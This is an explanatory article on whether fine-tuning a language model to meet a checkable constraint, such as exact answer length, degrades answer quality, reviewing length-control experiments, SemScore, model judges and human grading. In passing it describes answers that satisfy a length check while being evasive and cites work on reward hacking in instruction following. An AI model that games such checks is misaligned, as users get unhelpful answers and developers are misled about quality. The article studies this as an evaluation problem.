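# Does fine-tuning a language model for one narrow constraint lower the quality of its answers? Evidence from semantic similarity, model judges and human grading

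## The question, and the four measurements that answer it

Fine-tuning means training a general language model a little more so that it picks up a particular behaviour. Often that behaviour is following a constraint, a requirement on the form of an answer that a program can check, such as its length, its format or a word it must contain. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute every answer, so a developer who trains for a constraint needs to know whether the training made the answers worse.

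A carmaker might tune its voice assistant to speak for exactly eight seconds whenever the prompt asks for that, because long answers distract drivers. Schenke and Baumann (2025), in *Controlled Diversity*, give the car assistant as one reason to want exact control over length, and *TiCo* (2026) describes a working voice model tuned to speak for a stated number of seconds. Eight seconds hold about twenty words at ordinary speed. If the driver asks what the orange engine lamp means, the assistant might reply, "The engine computer has logged a fault. You can drive on gently, but see a garage soon; stop if it flashes." It might instead reply, "That's a great question about your orange engine lamp, and there are many things that could be worth knowing about it." Both replies are twenty-one words long and pass a stopwatch check. Constraint satisfaction, the share of answers that pass the check,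 is therefore the same for both, although only the first helps the driver.

The assistant may also have become worse at answering questions without a time limit, such as when the driver later parks and asks how the warranty works.

### How developers train for a constraint

Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with finished answers. Training adjusts the weights to make each token of the answer (a word or part of one) more probable given the text before it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the objective is the same as in pretraining, the original training on a huge body of text, except that developers exclude the prompt's tokens. For the car assistant, the examples would be questions that end with a request for an eight-second answer, each paired with an answer of that length. The model learns to imitate the whole answer, so it also learns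 anything else the answers have in common, such as a tone or a habit of hedging.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer labelled. When the preference is about length, a program can label the pairs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and measures both shifts against a frozen copy of the starting model. Because only the difference between the shifts matters, Lambert notes, both answers can become less probable during training as long as the rejected one falls further, and some of the lost probability may go to text that neither answer contained. This is at least one way that harmless-looking pairs could make other answers worse. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) doesn't need the frozen copy. It adds a term to the ordinary supervised objective that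 rewards high odds for the preferred answer compared with the rejected one.

Reinforcement learning with a verifier reward needs no stored answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, training makes the high-scoring answers more probable, and the cycle repeats. The score may be just 1 or 0, but the main reward in *TiCo* is graded. It equals exp(−d²/50), where d is the gap in seconds between the target and the model's own estimate of how long it has spoken. A perfect match scores 1, and a miss of five seconds scores about 0.61. The formula doesn't depend on what the assistant said, so the two replies about the engine lamp would get the same score.

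Each of these methods can update all the weights or only a small attachment. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the usual attachment, the low-rank adapter. It leaves an original weight matrix W₀ frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the model adds to it:

W = W₀ + BA

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but a rank-8 adapter for it has only 65,536 trainable numbers. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. An adapter this small can still change every answer while it is attached, but a developer can subtract it to recover W₀. A car maker who loads the adapter only for time-limited requests therefore leaves all other answers unchanged, including those for the parked driver.

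### What counts as a good answer

Response quality is how well an answer serves the request, regardless of whether it meets the constraint. An answer about the engine lamp should be correct (the lamp does signal a fault), complete (it covers what flashing means), relevant (it is about this lamp) and clear (a driver understands it on first hearing).

Researchers grade the quality of answers in different ways. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) had ten people grade answers for coverage, comprehensiveness, correctness and helpfulness, and also for verbosity and readability. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) used a single grade for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. A single grade is convenient, but some qualities can fall more than others. When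 Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues told chat models to avoid a punctuation mark or a common word, the grades for information fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as far as the grades for verbosity and readability. The answers still read fairly well but contained less information.

Testers can score the quality of an answer in three ways. The cheapest is to compute how close the answer is in meaning to a reference answer, which is a stored answer to the same prompt. Schenke and Baumann used SemScore, a measure of this kind. Such a measure can be no better than the reference answer, and it does not score correctness or completeness separately.

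A model judge is a language model prompted to grade an answer or to choose between two. The wording of the prompt matters. The prompt Yoon and colleagues used to rate quality includes an instruction to consider how well the answer conforms to the constraints, so the grade may partly reflect constraint satisfaction, which it was meant to exclude. Whether the judge sees one answer or two seems to matter even more. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used one judge to test one chat model, the constrained answers scored 3.5% worse than the unconstrained ones when graded singly and 23.4% worse when compared side by side. A judge that sees only a short, tidy answer can easily miss what it leaves out. Side-by-side grading could exaggerate the drop if judges favor long answers, but the human graders, who also saw pairs, found a 27% drop in comprehensiveness for the same model.

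The third way to measure answer quality is human grading. Human grades are slow and expensive to collect, and graders disagree. But the two cheaper methods are meant to predict human grades, so a tester has good reason to check either method against them.

### Four cells and three differences

Whichever measure the tester picks, they need to grade four sets of answers. The base policy, which is the model before the fine-tuning under study, and the tuned model should each answer the same requests twice, once as plain prompts and once as constrained prompts, with the constraint added. The grades below, out of ten, are invented for the car assistant.

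| Invented grades | Plain prompt | Constrained prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Tuned model | 7.8 | 6.5 |

In the top row, asking the base policy for an eight-second answer lowers its score by 8.0 − 7.0 = 1.0, before any fine-tuning. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because twenty words cannot hold as much as a hundred.

The right-hand column shows that training lowers the score on constrained prompts by a further 0.5, from 7.0 to 6.5. In another experiment, training could raise this score, because a model trained on short answers may write better ones.

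The left-hand column gives the collateral loss, which is how much training for the constraint lowered quality on plain prompts. Here it is 8.0 − 7.8 = 0.2. This loss affects the parked driver, who did not ask for a short answer but still got a slightly worse answer.

A tester who compared only the opposite corners, 8.0 and 6.5, would find a drop of 1.5 and might blame the training for all of it, although two thirds came from the request. A tester who looked only at plain prompts would find 0.2 and miss the larger loss on the prompts for which the maker did the tuning. The bottom row gives the tuned model's own request cost, 7.8 − 6.5 = 1.3, and the arithmetic ties it to the other three:

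request cost + further training loss = collateral loss + tuned model's request cost

1.0 + 0.5 = 0.2 + 1.3

So stating the constraint in the prompt lowers the tuned model's score by 0.3 more than it lowers the base policy's. That 0.3 is part of the 0.5 lost on constrained prompts.

The further quality loss from training may be overstated, because the base policy could have scored 7.0 by ignoring the time limit. If it speaks for twenty seconds when asked for eight, its grade is for a twenty-second answer, and part of the measured loss comes from keeping answers within the limit after training. Each constrained cell should therefore report constraint satisfaction alongside quality.

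Published experiments seldom fill all four cells. A model judge gave the voice model in *TiCo* an average of 3.32 on a five-point scale, against 3.31 for its base policy, while the model's average error in duration fell from 43.3% to 16.2%. This is good evidence that fine-tuning caused no further loss on requests with a constraint. But all 2,000 test items specified a duration, so the experiment did not measure collateral loss. Yoon and colleagues measured how much adding a constraint to a request lowers the quality of answers from several leading models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request scored 9.33 out of ten without a constraint. When the request also demanded exactly five numbers, the model replied with little more than a string of digits and scored 2.00.

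Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues took all four measurements, but for a different kind of training. They compared raw pretrained models with versions that had gone through instruction tuning, the broad training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. A model judge graded the comprehensiveness of answers to 40 prompts, with and without eight bans on punctuation, list formatting or common words. The raw Qwen-2.5-7B scored 5.82 on plain prompts and 6.23 on constrained ones, so the bans did not lower its score. The chat version's score fell by 4.31, from 8.97 to 4.66.

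The judge compared only answers from the same model, so differences within a row are more reliable than differences between rows. The raw model's quality also had less room to fall, because its plain answers were already mediocre. Even so, the pattern matters for every later comparison, because the base policy in a constraint experiment is usually a chat model. Earlier training may already have made that model's answers much worse when it is asked to follow a constraint, so finding no further loss shows only that the latest round of tuning did not add to the existing one.

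### Stated constraints and permanent habits

In the table, the prompt stated the constraint. A developer could also train the assistant to always speak for eight seconds without being asked. The plain and constrained prompts would then be the same text, so the two columns would be identical and the four cells would reduce to two. The only remaining difference, base policy minus tuned model, combines the quality lost to brevity regardless of training with the damage caused by the training.

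The tester can separate the two by putting the constraint in the base policy's prompt. Suppose, again with invented grades, that the base policy scores 8.0 without the instruction and 7.0 when asked to keep to eight seconds, and that the fine-tuned model scores 6.9. If the base policy did keep to eight seconds, then 1.0 of the 1.1 points lost comes from the brevity the maker wanted, and only 0.1 needs another explanation.

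Fine-tuning can also teach models a habit that nobody intended, such as giving short answers. *InstructReplay* (2026) describes three chat models that received supervised fine-tuning on 9,600 factual questions and answers. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, whereas the models' own answers to general instructions had averaged about 340. After tuning, one model, SmolLM3, wrote a single sentence in response to a prompt for which it had previously written a full letter, and the sentence broke the prompt's lowercase requirement. Across 60 tuned models, those whose answers had shrunk most also tended to lose most on IFEval, a test of checkable constraints (the rank correlation was 0.77). IFEval doesn't measure response quality, and a correlation cannot show that the shrinking caused the failures. But standard fine-tuning lowered scores by 11 points on length constraints and by 55 or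 more on requirements for structure or specific content, so the harm went well beyond answers of the wrong length.

A constraint that the maker meant to state in each prompt could also spread to prompts that leave it out. For example, an assistant tuned on prompts that ask for eight-second answers might give a parked driver only eight seconds on the warranty. Grading the tuned model's answers to prompts without the constraint would show any loss of quality, and counting the words in those answers would show whether the model was still keeping them short.

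## Training a model to hit exact lengths: a finding of no loss

Schenke and Baumann studied whether existing fine-tuning methods can teach a model to hit an exact length, and whether this makes its answers worse. They presented the work at a peer-reviewed workshop in Berlin in February 2025. Their trained models came close to most target lengths, and the researchers found no deterioration in the answers. Their evidence about length is much stronger than their evidence about answer quality.

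### How the training worked

Schenke and Baumann started with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, and trained it with QLoRA, which adds a low-rank adapter to a compressed copy of the frozen model. Their questions came from UltraChat, a collection of about a million conversations between two copies of ChatGPT. They took the first question and answer of each conversation, measured the answer, and added a sentence to the question requesting exactly that length, such as 812 characters. This works with almost any set of prompts and answers, because the stored answer always has the requested length.

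Each demand used one of four units: characters including spaces, letters and digits only, seconds of speech, or centimetres of print in 12-point Times New Roman. A program estimated the speaking time from the text. The test set had 1,280 new questions, 320 for each unit. The table gives the average gap between the demanded and actual lengths, as a percentage of the demanded length. An epoch here is one pass through 128,000 training examples.

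| Training | Mean deviation from target |
|---|---|
| None | 108% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 1 epoch | 7.61% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 3 epochs | 6.05% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10 epochs | 5.35% |
| 3 epochs, then ORPO | 3.12% |
| 3 epochs, then DPO | 4.64% |
| 3 epochs, then PPO | 7.16% |

The untrained model missed the requested length by 108% on average. An answer can be at most 100% too short, so some of its answers must have been more than twice as long as requested. One epoch of training removed most of the error. Schenke and Baumann stopped after three epochs because later gains were small and unsteady. They then tried three further methods on that model, of which ORPO helped most. They suggest that matching a length may be simple enough for a model to learn mainly by imitation, which ORPO keeps as part of its objective.

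Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, made the model less accurate. The published formula for its reward contains an error:

r(y) = (length of y − target length)²

PPO trains a model to increase its reward. Under this formula, an exact hit gets a reward of 0 and a miss of 100 characters gets 10,000, so the model would learn to miss. The formula needs a minus sign in front. Schenke and Baumann write that they want to minimise the difference, so the sign may be missing only in print. Long training with the wrong sign would probably have pushed the error far above 7.16%, but the PPO run used only 8,000 examples, and PPO also penalises a model for moving far from its starting point. The result therefore can't show whether the code had the same error, and it is poor evidence against reinforcement learning for length control.

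### Short targets and word counts

The averages apply to lengths like those in the training data, which were mostly long. To show what happens at other lengths, Schenke and Baumann asked the ORPO model for the airspeed of an unladen swallow, a question from the film *Monty Python and the Holy Grail*, and varied the number of characters they requested. For targets between 100 and 300 characters, the answers were at most about 10% off. For a target of 50 characters the model wrote 106, and for a target of 10 it wrote 74.

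The useful reply about the engine lamp has 107 characters, so an eight-second limit is near the bottom of the range that worked in this example, and a four-second limit might well fail. Other trained methods have the same weakness. *Progress Ratio Embeddings* (2025) reports that an earlier technique, which encodes the remaining length as a position signal inside the model, controls length correctly only within the range of lengths used in training.

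The models also failed when a prompt set the length in words, a unit absent from their training. This is a little surprising, because longer texts have more words as well as more characters, so a model that had learned to track the size of its text should have done fairly well. Perhaps the models learned only how much text goes with a given number in each of the four phrasings used in training. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, got better transfer by interrupting the model after each sentence to insert a running count. A model trained this way with counts of tokens, words and sentences also beat the untrained model on targets in characters.

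Some developers may not need training. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) describes a prompt with counting rules and countdown markers that produced the exact length about 99% of the time. This method doesn't change the weights, so it can't damage the model's other abilities.

### Learning from ChatGPT's answers or from the model's own

Schenke and Baumann trained their ORPO model, Model 1, on answers that ChatGPT wrote, so it may have learned ChatGPT's tone and opinions along with the lengths. They therefore trained Model 2 with the same three epochs followed by ORPO, but on answers that the untrained Llama gave to the same questions. They measured the length of each Llama answer, then added a request for that length to the question.

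A short calculation shows why this should limit the drift. Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the base policy gives the answer y to the plain question x, and let P₀(L | x) be the probability that its answer has length L. Supervised fine-tuning that fitted Model 2's data perfectly would give each answer y of length L the probability

π(y | x, L) = π₀(y | x) / P₀(L | x)

and would give every answer of a different length a probability of zero. Suppose Llama answers some question in exactly 500 characters one time in a hundred. When a user asks for 500 characters, the perfectly trained model would choose among those same answers, each now a hundred times as likely as before. It would write nothing that Llama could not have written without the demand. For Model 1 the formula would contain ChatGPT's probabilities instead, so a perfect fit would make the model imitate ChatGPT.

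Real training never fits the data perfectly, and the formula covers only prompts that specify a length. It also preserves the base policy's mistakes. But it helps explain the trouble with short targets. If Llama almost never answers a question in ten characters, its answers contain hardly any examples to learn from.

The effect on other prompts depends on how much the weights have to change. *MixSD* (2026) proposes that learning tokens to which a model already assigns high probability takes very little change, whereas learning unlikely tokens forces changes that disrupt its earlier behaviour. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested a similar idea on Llama 2. They trained one copy on the supplied solutions to school arithmetic problems and another on solutions that the model had first rewritten in its own words.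 They then used AlpacaEval, in which a model judge compares answers to 805 general requests with those of an older OpenAI model. Llama 2 won 66.0% of these comparisons before training, 23.4% after training on the supplied solutions and 66.7% after training on the rewritten ones.

This very large difference doesn't appear with all data. When Yang and colleagues trained on a programming dataset, the win rate rose to about 76% whether or not the model had rewritten the answers.

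*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the present question because one of its training tasks was following checkable constraints. The researchers measured how far accuracy fell on other tasks, such as knowledge, mathematics and safety. After training on constraints, a small Llama model lost 6.9 points if the training answers were its own and 26.2 points if they came from a much larger Llama. When the training task was a multiple-choice knowledge test, the model lost more with its own answers (34.6 points) than with the larger model's (28.9). They conclude that answers from the initial model alone are "not enough" to prevent forgetting, which was mild or absent when the model wrote fresh answers at the start of every epoch.

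Chen and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt and discarded those that failed the check, so their training data favoured some of the model's answers over others. Schenke and Baumann changed the requested length to match each answer, so they didn't have to discard any for having the wrong length. This difference might matter because Schenke and Baumann's method should keep the data closer to the model's ordinary behaviour.

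Staying close to the base model may itself protect a model from forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured closeness by KL divergence, which grows as the tuned model's probabilities move away from the base model's. They found that divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot, and a simple curve accounted for 71% of the variation across their language models. In a small image-classification experiment, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when they chose the training labels to keep the divergence as low as possible. Chen and colleagues found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52, and in some cases the model that had moved further from its base forgot less.

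The safeguard made Model 2 less precise than Model 1 at hitting its length targets, although Schenke and Baumann plot the gap without stating an average or explaining it. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) found a much larger loss with one model when they tested a related method: the model writes its own answers during training, while a copy with the correct answer in its prompt supplies the target probabilities. With Llama 3.1 8B, this left the average on five general benchmarks unchanged at 65.98%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 63.97%. But the model's accuracy at the new task, using software tools, fell from 52.57% to 35.05%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 65.98%. Qwen3-8B learned the task slightly better with its own answers than with ordinary fine-tuning but lost more of its general ability, so the trade-off between learning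 a task and keeping general ability can differ between models.

### The argument that nothing was lost

Schenke and Baumann checked the quality of the answers by using SemScore to compare them with reference answers and a program to check grammar and spelling. They used no human graders or model judge. Model 2's answers were as similar to the reference answers as the base policy's were, while Model 1's had become more similar to ChatGPT's. Neither measure showed what they call "relevant changes", and they conclude that training for length "does not lead to response deterioration".

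They are more cautious in the abstract, where they write that the method "may change the response quality" if another model wrote the training answers, and that training on the model's own answers "eliminates this issue". So in the abstract they firmly claim no loss only for Model 2.

The conclusion needs four premises:

1. The reference answers are good answers.
2. When an answer gets worse, it becomes less similar to its reference answer or less grammatical.
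3. Similarity and grammar stayed the same, apart from differences too small to matter.
4. The test prompts are like the requests that users will make.

The reference answers came from ChatGPT and from Llama before the length training. Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *SEMSCORE*, the paper that introduced the measure, advise having a person write or at least check the reference answers. Llama's original answers help show whether training changed the model, but they are a poor standard of quality. If Llama got a fact wrong, a tuned model that corrects the mistake may score lower than one that repeats it.

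Model 1 learned to imitate ChatGPT's answers, so its similarity to them would rise even if it had copied only their style, as Schenke and Baumann recognise. In the UltraChat data, the requested length is the length of ChatGPT's answer, so a tuned model that hits the target writes an answer as long as the reference, while the base policy often wrote one of a very different length. If similar length by itself raises SemScore, that too could have hidden some loss of content.

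The swallow answers are the best test of whether a worse answer must also look less similar or less grammatical. These are the speeds that Model 1 gave, in miles per hour:

| Characters demanded | Airspeed in the answer |
|---|---|
| 10 | None |
| 50 | 80 |
| 100 | 30 |
| 150 | None: the question is a joke and the speed "not measurable" |
| 200 | 80–90 |
| 250 | 80–100, but up to 25 for some species |
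| 300 | 70–80, but at most 45 for European and 35 for American swallows |

Wild barn swallows fly at 3.7 to 19.4 metres per second (about 8 to 43 miles per hour) and average 9.5 (about 21 miles per hour), according to *Flight energetics of barn swallows across speeds*. Four of the seven answers therefore contain speeds far above this range, and two of those four also contradict themselves. A grammar checker would not catch these errors. A similarity score would change little if an answer said 80 instead of 20, because the rest of the sentence would be the same. Schenke and Baumann note the spread of speeds themselves and say that such aspects "are not well represented" in measures like SemScore.

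The example doesn't prove that training caused the errors, because the paper doesn't show how Llama answered the same prompts before training. Llama may have been just as unreliable about swallows then. Three of the seven answers open with the stock phrase "As an AI language model", which shows some of ChatGPT's influence. Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning can damage a model's knowledge. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports experiments that taught models new facts. Accuracy on held-out facts was 0.91 when training limited shifts in the model's output probabilities, but between 0.78 and 0.84 with several methods that restricted changes to the weights instead, close to ordinary fine-tuning. A test of similarity and grammar could miss such a loss.

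Readers can't check whether the scores stayed level, because Schenke and Baumann report no SemScore values or confidence intervals and don't define how large a change would count as relevant. They also describe the measure as "the F1 measure of SemScore". An F1 score combines precision and recall, but SemScore is a single cosine similarity between two embeddings, which has neither. BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token, does produce an F1, so they may have used that or a similar measure under the wrong name.

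The missing numbers would have been informative because the test set was fairly large. If the change in similarity had a standard deviation of 0.1 across the 1,280 prompts, the 95% interval around the average change would be about ±0.005. That would be narrow enough to rule out all but a very small fall in similarity, though it would not show how much such a fall matters to a reader.

Every test prompt seems to have included a length demand. Schenke and Baumann describe the test set by its distribution of lengths and mention no test on prompts without a length demand. If all the prompts had one, the experiment compared the base policy with the tuned models only on constrained prompts and did not measure whether tuning lowered the quality of answers to other prompts.

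### Tests with model judges

Xiao and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on its own answers but measured quality differently, which makes their study a useful check on Model 2. They gave the model 10,240 general questions with random length targets. When an answer missed its target, they changed the target in the prompt to match the answer, give or take a few tokens or words. They did not filter the answers for quality. A model judge then scored new answers for correctness and helpfulness.

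| Unit of the length demand | Quality before | Quality after | Mean length error before | Mean length error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 7.44 | 7.49 | 70.0 | 31.9 |
| Words | 7.45 | 7.46 | 39.6 | 29.2 |
| Sentences | 7.26 | 7.50 | 3.52 | 3.43 |

Quality did not fall for any of the units. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with scores rising by 0.02 to 0.61. This is better evidence than similarity to a reference, because the judge was at least asked about correctness. But the length control was modest. The share of answers with exactly the right number of sentences even fell, from 33% to 11%, so these models may have kept their quality partly because they had not learned to follow the length requirement very strictly.

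Xiao and colleagues checked their judge against five graduate students and found 72% to 86% agreement, but the check used 50 pairs of summaries, not answers to general questions. The judge also appears to have scored each answer separately, which can miss losses in quality that a side-by-side comparison would show.

Xiao and colleagues also found that training a model on its own answers can still lower quality. They used the same training data for RULER, a method that states the desired number of words through a special added token. The length error fell slightly further, to 27.3 words, but the quality score dropped from 7.45 to 6.10. They suspect that the unfamiliar token disturbed the model's writing. Because the training answers were the same, the way a developer states the constraint can also affect quality.

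All of these scores come from prompts that specify a length. For plain prompts, the most relevant result is from Chen and colleagues, who ran AlpacaEval on Llama 3.1 8B before and after training it to follow checkable constraints. This time the judge compared the model's answers with GPT-4's. The win rate fell from 41.6% to 23.5% after training on answers from the larger Llama. It was 43.1% after reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from answers it has just written.

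The constraints were more varied than Schenke and Baumann's and the training setup differed, so the fall may not be the same size for Model 1. But Model 1 also learned to follow a constraint from another model's answers, and its answers to ordinary questions could have worsened in a similar way without the published tests showing it. Model 2 was probably at less risk, because rewritten answers protected Llama 2 well in the arithmetic experiment. To find out, someone would have to give both models the UltraChat questions without the added sentence and grade their answers.

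## How SemScore works and what its validation showed

Schenke and Baumann's finding that quality did not fall rests largely on SemScore. Aynetdinov and Akbik, who proposed the measure, tested it on twelve language models and found that it ranked them in almost the same order as human graders did. But most of the twelve were easy to tell apart, while a developer who has just fine-tuned a model has to compare two very similar models.

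### From two texts to one number

Older measures count the words that an answer shares with the reference. One instruction in the test set asked what people say when someone arrives safely. The reference answer was "Glad you made it safe and sound", and a model wrote "Thank goodness you arrived without any issues". A human grader gave the model's answer the top grade. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts have in the same order, with gaps allowed. These two sentences have seven words each and share only "you", so their ROUGE-L score is 1/7, or 0.143.

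SemScore compares embeddings instead. An encoder, a model that turns text into an embedding, processes the answer and the reference separately and never receives the question. Aynetdinov and Akbik chose all-mpnet-base-v2, which produces embeddings of 768 numbers. Its makers trained it on a billion pairs of sentences to give related sentences similar embeddings.

The score for one answer is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. If a is the embedding of the answer and r that of the reference, then

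cos(a, r) = (a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + a₇₆₈r₇₆₈) / (‖a‖ × ‖r‖)

where ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result lies between −1 and 1. A model's SemScore is the average over all n prompts in the test set:

SemScore = (1/n) × [cos(a⁽¹⁾, r⁽¹⁾) + … + cos(a⁽ⁿ⁾, r⁽ⁿ⁾)]

Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, and that the reference answer about the engine lamp had the embedding (3, 4). Let the helpful reply be at (4, 3) and the evasive one at (5, 0). All three have length 5, so the scores are

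helpful reply: (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 24/25 = 0.96

evasive reply: (5 × 3 + 0 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 15/25 = 0.60

Moving the helpful reply to (8, 6) would leave its score at 0.96, because the score depends only on the vector's direction. If the assistant gave the helpful reply and then scored 0.80 on a question about the warranty, its SemScore over the two prompts would be the mean, 0.88.

A single score is hard to interpret. *SemScore: Evaluating LLMs with Semantic Similarity*, a community article published on the Hugging Face website in March 2024, gives cosine similarities for pairs of words, computed with the same encoder. Lemon and orange score 0.534, and lemon and car score 0.291, so a score of 0.29 doesn't mean that two texts share 29% of their meaning. A tester can learn from a model's score only by comparing it with another model's.

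### The test on twelve models

Aynetdinov and Akbik used 252 instructions that another research team had written to resemble real requests, from blog posts to coding and logic problems. Human experts had written a reference answer for each. The earlier team had also graded answers from GPT-3 and seven tuned versions of it as A (valid and satisfying), B (minor errors), C (significant errors) or D (irrelevant or invalid). Aynetdinov and Akbik added GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, LLaMA and Alpaca (a tuned version of LLaMA). One expert graded most of the new answers, and a second graded a sample as a check. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.63, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

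They then turned the letters into numbers, averaged them for each model, and compared these averages with each model's average on nine automatic measures. Kendall's tau shows how well two measures agree on the order of the models. Pearson's r shows how closely the two sets of averages follow a straight line.

| Measure | Kendall's tau | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
| SemScore | 0.879 | 0.970 |
| BERTScore | 0.848 | 0.944 |
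| Model judge (GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct) | 0.840 | 0.911 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.788 | 0.933 |
| BLEU (shared short runs of words) | 0.667 | 0.865 |

A GPT-4 judge reached 0.855 and 0.863, but on only eleven models, because Aynetdinov and Akbik didn't let it grade GPT-4's answers. They concluded that SemScore agreed best with human grades, ahead of model judges. Those judges date from 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

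The published ranks show what a tau of 0.879 amounts to. Twelve models form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. With no ties, tau is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total. SemScore reversed four pairs:

τ = (62 − 4) / 66 = 0.879

| Reversed pair | Human ranks | SemScore ranks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, text-davinci-003 | 2, 3 | 4, 2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, text-davinci-002 | 2, 4 | 4, 3 |
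| GPT-3 tuned with Self-Instruct, Alpaca | 6, 7 | 7, 6 |
| Untuned GPT-3, untuned LLaMA | 11, 12 | 12, 11 |

BERTScore reversed the same four pairs as SemScore and one more, GPT-4 and text-davinci-003, so SemScore's lead in tau comes from a single pair of models. ROUGE-L reversed seven pairs.

SemScore ordered four pairs of models differently from the human graders, and the models in each pair were close together in the human ranking. It reversed three of the 11 pairs of immediate neighbours, one of the 10 pairs two ranks apart, and none of the 45 pairs further apart. Tau for the immediate neighbours alone would be (8 − 3) / 11, or about 0.45. The most striking error involves GPT-3.5-turbo, which the human graders ranked second and SemScore ranked fourth, behind two older models.

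The human ranking may itself be wrong in places. In each of the four reversed pairs, the earlier team graded one model and Aynetdinov and Akbik's expert graded the other. SemScore reversed none of the seven neighbouring pairs in which one team graded both models, but three of the four in which different teams did. If one team graded more strictly than the other, the grading may explain some of these errors. The GPT-4 judge ordered all four disputed pairs as the humans had, which is some evidence for the human ranking. However, that judge might be biased towards GPT-3.5-turbo, a closely related model. It also ranked Alpaca last of the eleven models, below both untuned ones. With so few neighbouring pairs, the experiment can't show how well SemScore separates similar models.

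The Pearson figure of 0.970 is higher still, but a wide spread of quality among the models can produce a high value almost by itself. If people give four models average grades of 1, 2, 9 and 10, and an automatic measure gives them 2, 1, 10 and 9, the measure gets both close comparisons wrong. Pearson's r is still 0.97, while Kendall's tau is only 0.33. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, showed that systems much better or worse than the rest (outliers) often led researchers to trust measures of machine translation too much. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) repeats the warning for generated text more broadly and recommends checking whether a measure picks the better system of each pair.

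The Hugging Face article reports a test of SemScore on another set of models, using conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. There were no human reference answers, so the test used GPT-4's. The resulting ranking was close to the one from users' votes, but it placed WizardLM-13B and FastChat-T5-3B too high and PaLM 2 too low. These models also differed widely in quality, so this test, too, supports using SemScore only to roughly rank a mixed group of models.

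### When the models are nearly alike

Aynetdinov and Akbik tested models ranging from untuned GPT-3, which often failed to follow an instruction at all, to GPT-4. A tuned model and its base policy are about as close in quality as adjacent models in that ranking, or closer. Several studies have measured how agreement with people changes when the systems being compared are close in quality.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, did this for programs that summarise news, recalculating Kendall's tau using only pairs of systems with similar automatic scores. On a dataset with 16 systems, BERTScore had a tau of 0.77 over all pairs but 0.42 over the fifth of pairs with the closest scores. They also tested ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, on pairs that differed by no more than about half a ROUGE point, the gain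 researchers typically reported for a new summariser. Tau for these pairs was 0.08 on one dataset and 0.0 on the other, so ROUGE-1 predicted the human order about as well as chance.

Part of this fall may come from the human grades, because people judged only 100 summaries per system and can also put two similar systems in the wrong order. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by dropping every pair whose human ratings had overlapping 95% confidence intervals. The study tested model judges rather than similarity scores, using 18 chat models and ratings from Chatbot Arena. Across all 18 models, the best judges' rankings had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the human ranking. Among close pairs, agreement dropped sharply for almost every judge. With GPT-4o as the judge and the AlpacaEval prompts, it fell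 by 25 points for models about 40 rating points apart. Gao and colleagues mention checkpoints tuned from one pretrained model as an important case of this problem, so a developer can't avoid it just by replacing SemScore with a model judge.

The correlation with human grades doesn't always fall when only the best systems are compared. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) compared top summarisers on several datasets. On some, the correlation turned negative as the group shrank, but on one, the ROUGE measures correlated better with human grades. The result can depend on which systems and texts researchers choose.

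SemScore should also compare a tuned model with its base policy more reliably than it compares two unrelated models. The tuned model and its base share most of their style, so if SemScore scores a certain tone too low, it may do so equally for both and leave the difference between their scores unaffected. This helps only if the tuning didn't change that style. Training for a constraint often changes length, layout or phrasing on purpose, and those changes may shift the score whether or not the answers got worse. None of the studies above tested a model before and after constraint training, so we can only infer how well SemScore works in that case.

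### Averages and single answers

A measure can rank models well and still be poor at grading any one answer. Suppose several models answer the same n prompts, and each answer gets an automatic score x and a human grade h. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) sets out the two usual ways to compare the scores with the grades:

model-level correlation = corr(each model's average x, each model's average h)

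answer-level correlation = (1/n) × [corr on prompt 1 + … + corr on prompt n]

The first averages each model's scores across prompts and then correlates the averages. The second correlates the models' scores on each prompt separately and then averages the correlations.

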